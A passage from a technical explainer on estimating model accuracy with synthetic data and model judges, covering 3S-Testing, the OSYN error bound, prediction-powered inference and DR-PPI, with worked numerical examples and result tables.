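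*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) introduced 3S-Testing, an early method built on this idea. It works on tabular data, such as census records with columns for age, race and income. The evaluator fits a generative model to the real test set, uses it to generate many new rows for the group of interest, and measures the classifier's accuracy on those rows. This process adds no new information, but the generator can still help because it learns relationships from the whole table, such as how education relates to income, and applies them to a group with few rows of its own.

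The team compared the results with accuracy on a much larger held-out set of real data. For groups defined by two attributes at once, such as young women, the average error was 11.90 with synthetic rows and 20.29 with the real test set alone, presumably in percentage points. The error with synthetic rows is still large. Adding the real rows back to the synthetic ones almost always gave better estimates than the real test set alone.

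3S-Testing can also estimate accuracy in a new population. In one experiment, van Breugel and colleagues estimated how classifiers for American cancer patients would perform on British patients. They took some characteristics of the British patients and had a generator trained on American records fill in the rest. The accuracy estimates were off by about 2 points on average, compared with about 25 for the American test set, and they ranked the classifiers correctly. This relies on the assumption that the remaining characteristics depend on the known ones in the same way in both countries.

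To estimate uncertainty, the method trains several generators from different random starting points and measures how much their results vary. The resulting intervals were narrower than bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the real test set, and contained the true accuracy more often. However, all the generators learn from the same rows, so a mistake they share doesn't widen the interval. The team warns that the method can fail with only a handful of real samples. A generator can't learn much about a group from three rows if that group differs from everyone else.

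### A lower limit on a model's error rate

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, tried to put such estimates on firmer ground. They proved a lower limit on a classifier's true error rate, the share of mistakes it would make over the whole target use. Their method divides the space of possible items into regions, each centred on one real item, and sorts the synthetic items into these regions. The limit is

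$$\text{true error}\ \ge\ \left(\sqrt{F-\varepsilon-B+D}-\sqrt{D}\right)^2.$$

$F$ is the error rate on the synthetic items. The term $\varepsilon$ is the average difference in outcome between a synthetic item and the real item in its region, so a synthetic item counts against the classifier only to the extent that its real neighbour does too. $B$ and $D$ allow for chance, and $D$ becomes tiny when there are many synthetic items. The team's program, OSYN, generates many items and keeps those that maximize the limit.

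The proof assumes that the real items are a random sample and that synthetic items fall into each region as often as real ones do in the target use. Nobody knows those frequencies, so OSYN uses the generator's frequencies instead.

A step in the proof also shows that $F-\varepsilon$ can't exceed the error rate on the real items, reweighted by how many synthetic items fall into each region. Synthetic items can therefore change how much each real mistake counts, but they can't provide evidence of new kinds of mistake. $B$ also depends on the number of real items when each has its own region. At a confidence level of about 80%, which the team used in one experiment, $B$ is at least about 4 points with 500 real items and 9 points with 100.

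In the main experiments, OSYN's limits were close to the true error rates. For example, a classifier that predicted which customers would accept a bank's offer had a true error rate of 9.7%. OSYN's lower limit was 8.5%, the plain error rate on synthetic items was 18.4%, and a bootstrap lower limit based on the real items was 20.8%.

The comparison favors OSYN more than it appears to. The team deliberately skewed the 500 real items so that 40% were customers who had accepted, compared with 11.7% in the full data. This breaks the proof's assumption of random sampling, so the theorem does not guarantee the good results, which are experimental findings. The skew also puts the bootstrap at a disadvantage, and it would have done better if the team had reweighted the two kinds of customer to their known shares. The generator had also learned from a large set of real data that a builder short of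 real items would not have.

When the team trained the same kind of generator on the small skewed set, a neural network's error rate on the generator's raw output was 46.5%, although its true error rate was 10.5%. OSYN's lower limit on the error rate was still sensible, at 8.3%. But a lower limit can't show that a system is good enough, and Hoang Thanh and colleagues have no matching upper limit. They also have not tested the method on text or images.

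### Prediction-powered inference

Builders often have plenty of real inputs but few trustworthy labels. A shop may have a log of 10,000 conversations with its assistant and no record of which ones went well. A language model can judge them all cheaply, but its judgements may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects them with a small number of human labels:

1. The model judge scores all the real conversations.
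2. Experts label a small random sample of them.
3. The evaluator compares the judge's scores with the experts' labels on that sample and uses the result to correct the judge's average over the rest.

Let $Y_i$ be the expert's label for conversation $i$ and $f(X_i)$ the judge's score. With $n$ conversations that have expert labels and $N$ others, the estimate of the true success rate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i+\lambda\left(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(X'_j)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(X_i)\right).$$

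Suppose experts approve 75% of the 100 conversations they read, while the judge approves 84% of those and 80% of the others. The judge approves too many conversations, but its lower approval rate on the others suggests that the experts happened to get an easier sample. With λ = 1, the estimate is 75 + (80 − 84) = 71%. With λ = 0.5 it is 73%, and with λ = 0 it stays at 75% because the evaluator ignores the judge.

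If both sets are random samples from the same population, the judge has the same expected average on each. The two averages then cancel in expectation, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even with a very poor judge. The choice of λ only affects precision. The best value is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(f)},$$

and it gives an effective sample size of

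$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,\dfrac{N}{n+N}},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' labels. In an example from Hou and Wang, 100 labelled and 900 unlabelled cases with a correlation of 0.6 are as informative as about 148 labelled cases.

Hou and Wang describe survey experiments in which setting λ to 1 made estimates less precise than using human answers alone, while a tuned λ raised the effective sample size by about 14% in one study of diets.

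### How many labels PPI saves

In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) give a rule of thumb that the share of labels saved is about ρ², the square of the correlation, when unlabelled cases are plentiful. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the labels, and a correlation of 0.9 saves about 80%. They calculated how many labels three medical studies would need with and without predictions.

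| Task | ρ² | Labels needed without predictions | With predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportions of two types of pancreas cell | 0.98 | 785 | 306 |
| Average blood pressure | 0.26 | 187 | 142 |
| Frequency of melanoma in skin images | below 0.05 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

The cell study saved less than the rule predicts because it had only 500 unlabelled cells. The melanoma result is more surprising, since the classifier was fairly good. Given one image with melanoma and one without, it scored the melanoma image higher 83% of the time. But the correlation stayed low because only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma. A builder estimating how often an assistant makes a rare but dangerous mistake could have the same problem, even with a judge that looks accurate.

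*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) tested PPI on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations that experts had already marked as risky or safe. The experts marked 52.5% as risky, while a language model judge's estimate was about 65.5%. In each of 1,000 trials, the team hid all but 100 expert labels and estimated the share of risky conversations. Adding the judge's scores made the 100 labels as informative as 143 to 157 labels, depending on how the team chose the conversations to label. PPI's intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, whereas intervals based on the judge alone usually missed it.

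To compare two systems, the judge has to predict which one did better on each input, and by how much. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the experts' score differences and the judge's. This can be much lower than the correlation for either system alone. If a judge's scores mainly reflect how hard each input is, they may track the experts' scores well for each system, but the difficulty cancels out when one system's score is subtracted from the other's. A constant preference, such as three extra points for one system on every input, does no harm because the correction removes it.

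All these results require the labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same population. Merad and colleagues say evaluators violate this assumption more often than any other, typically by using labels older than the cases they are supposed to correct. The formulas also need a reasonable number of labels, and Chen and colleagues found them least accurate with fewer than about 25.

### Why PPI doesn't correct generated inputs

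A builder with few real conversations might generate 10,000 more and use them as the unlabelled set. The judge's two averages then no longer cancel. If $P$ is the distribution of real inputs and $Q$ that of generated ones, the expected value of the estimate is

$$E_P[Y]+\lambda\left(E_Q[f]-E_P[f]\right),$$

so the bias is λ times the difference between the judge's average scores on generated and real inputs. If the judge approves 90% of the assistant's generated conversations and 75% of its real ones, and λ is 0.8, the estimate is 12 points too high. Generating more conversations doesn't reduce this bias. Nor does the formula for λ\*, which minimises random error on the assumption that there is no bias.

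Perfect labels would not solve the problem either. If the judge always agrees with the experts, then $f=Y$ and the PPI estimate becomes

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{real score}+\lambda\times\text{synthetic score}.$$

This is the weighted average from the start of this section, with λ in place of $w$, and its bias is λΔ. PPI can correct wrong labels on real inputs, but with generated inputs the builder again needs to know the gap.

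Reweighting the generated items so that each topic is as common as in real use can improve an estimate, but it can also make it worse. Hou and Wang give an example with two equally large groups, in which 30% of the first and 70% of the second would say yes, so the true average is 50%. The generator produces the first group 70% of the time and overstates the yes rate by 10 points in both groups, giving 40% and 80%. Its average is 52%, close to the true value because the two errors nearly cancel. Correcting the group sizes raises the average to 60%. A benchmark with a small overall gap may therefore contain two large errors that offset each other, and they could stop canceling with a new system or a different mix of topics.

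### Matching generated cases to real starting points

Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, developed a version of PPI for data in which both the cases and their outcomes are synthetic. Their problem is to predict how well a new set of decisions would work from records of old ones. A hospital might want to know how patients would fare under a new dosing rule when all its records come from the old rule. One of their methods, DR-PPI, has the following steps:

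1. Split the real records in half and fit a generator to the first half.
2. Generate many patient histories under the new rule and average their outcomes.
3. For each real patient in the second half, generate histories that begin in the same condition, and subtract their average outcome from the real one. The real outcomes get more weight if the new rule would have led to the same doses.
4. Add the average of these differences to the result of step 2.
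5. Swap the halves, repeat the process and average the two results.

Step 4 removes the error that the generator introduces in step 2, since both steps start from the same population of patients. Mandyam and colleagues prove that the resulting intervals reach their stated coverage as the amount of data grows, even if the generator is wrong.

They compared the widths of 95% intervals in three simulations and one set of hospital records:

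| Task | Narrowest valid interval from real data only | Real and synthetic data pooled | DR-PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing stock | 1,930 | 55 (missed the true value) | 1,918 |
| Treating sepsis | 1.23 | 0.008 (missed) | 1.19 |
| Controlling a running robot | 272 | 152 (missed) | 282 |
| Replacing potassium in patients | 1.09 | 0.008 (missed) | 1.19 |

Pooling produced very narrow intervals that missed the true value in all four tasks. DR-PPI's intervals contained it in 96% to 98% of repeated runs. But they were at most about 3% narrower than the best intervals from real data alone, and in two tasks they were wider, so the synthetic data hardly helped. Mandyam and colleagues suggest calculating both intervals and using the narrower one. Choosing after seeing both can reduce how often the interval contains the true value, so a rigorous rule is needed, which they leave for later work.

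They did not test the method on language model benchmarks, but a builder could apply the same idea to simulated users. Suppose a shop has the opening messages of 5,000 real customers, and a random 100 of those customers went on to talk to its new assistant. A simulated user could continue the conversation from each of the 5,000 messages. If the assistant succeeds in 80% of all the simulated conversations, 78% of the simulated conversations that start from those 100 customers' messages, and 66% of the real conversations, the estimated success rate with λ = 1 is 66 + (80 − 78) = 68%.

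This is ordinary PPI with the simulated result as the prediction, so the number of real conversations it saves depends on how well simulated success predicts real success for the same customer. A correlation of 0.4 would save at most about 16% of them. Simulating each customer ten times would make the predictions steadier, but the shop would still have only 5,000 opening messages to start from. If a model had also written those messages, the bias from generated inputs would return.
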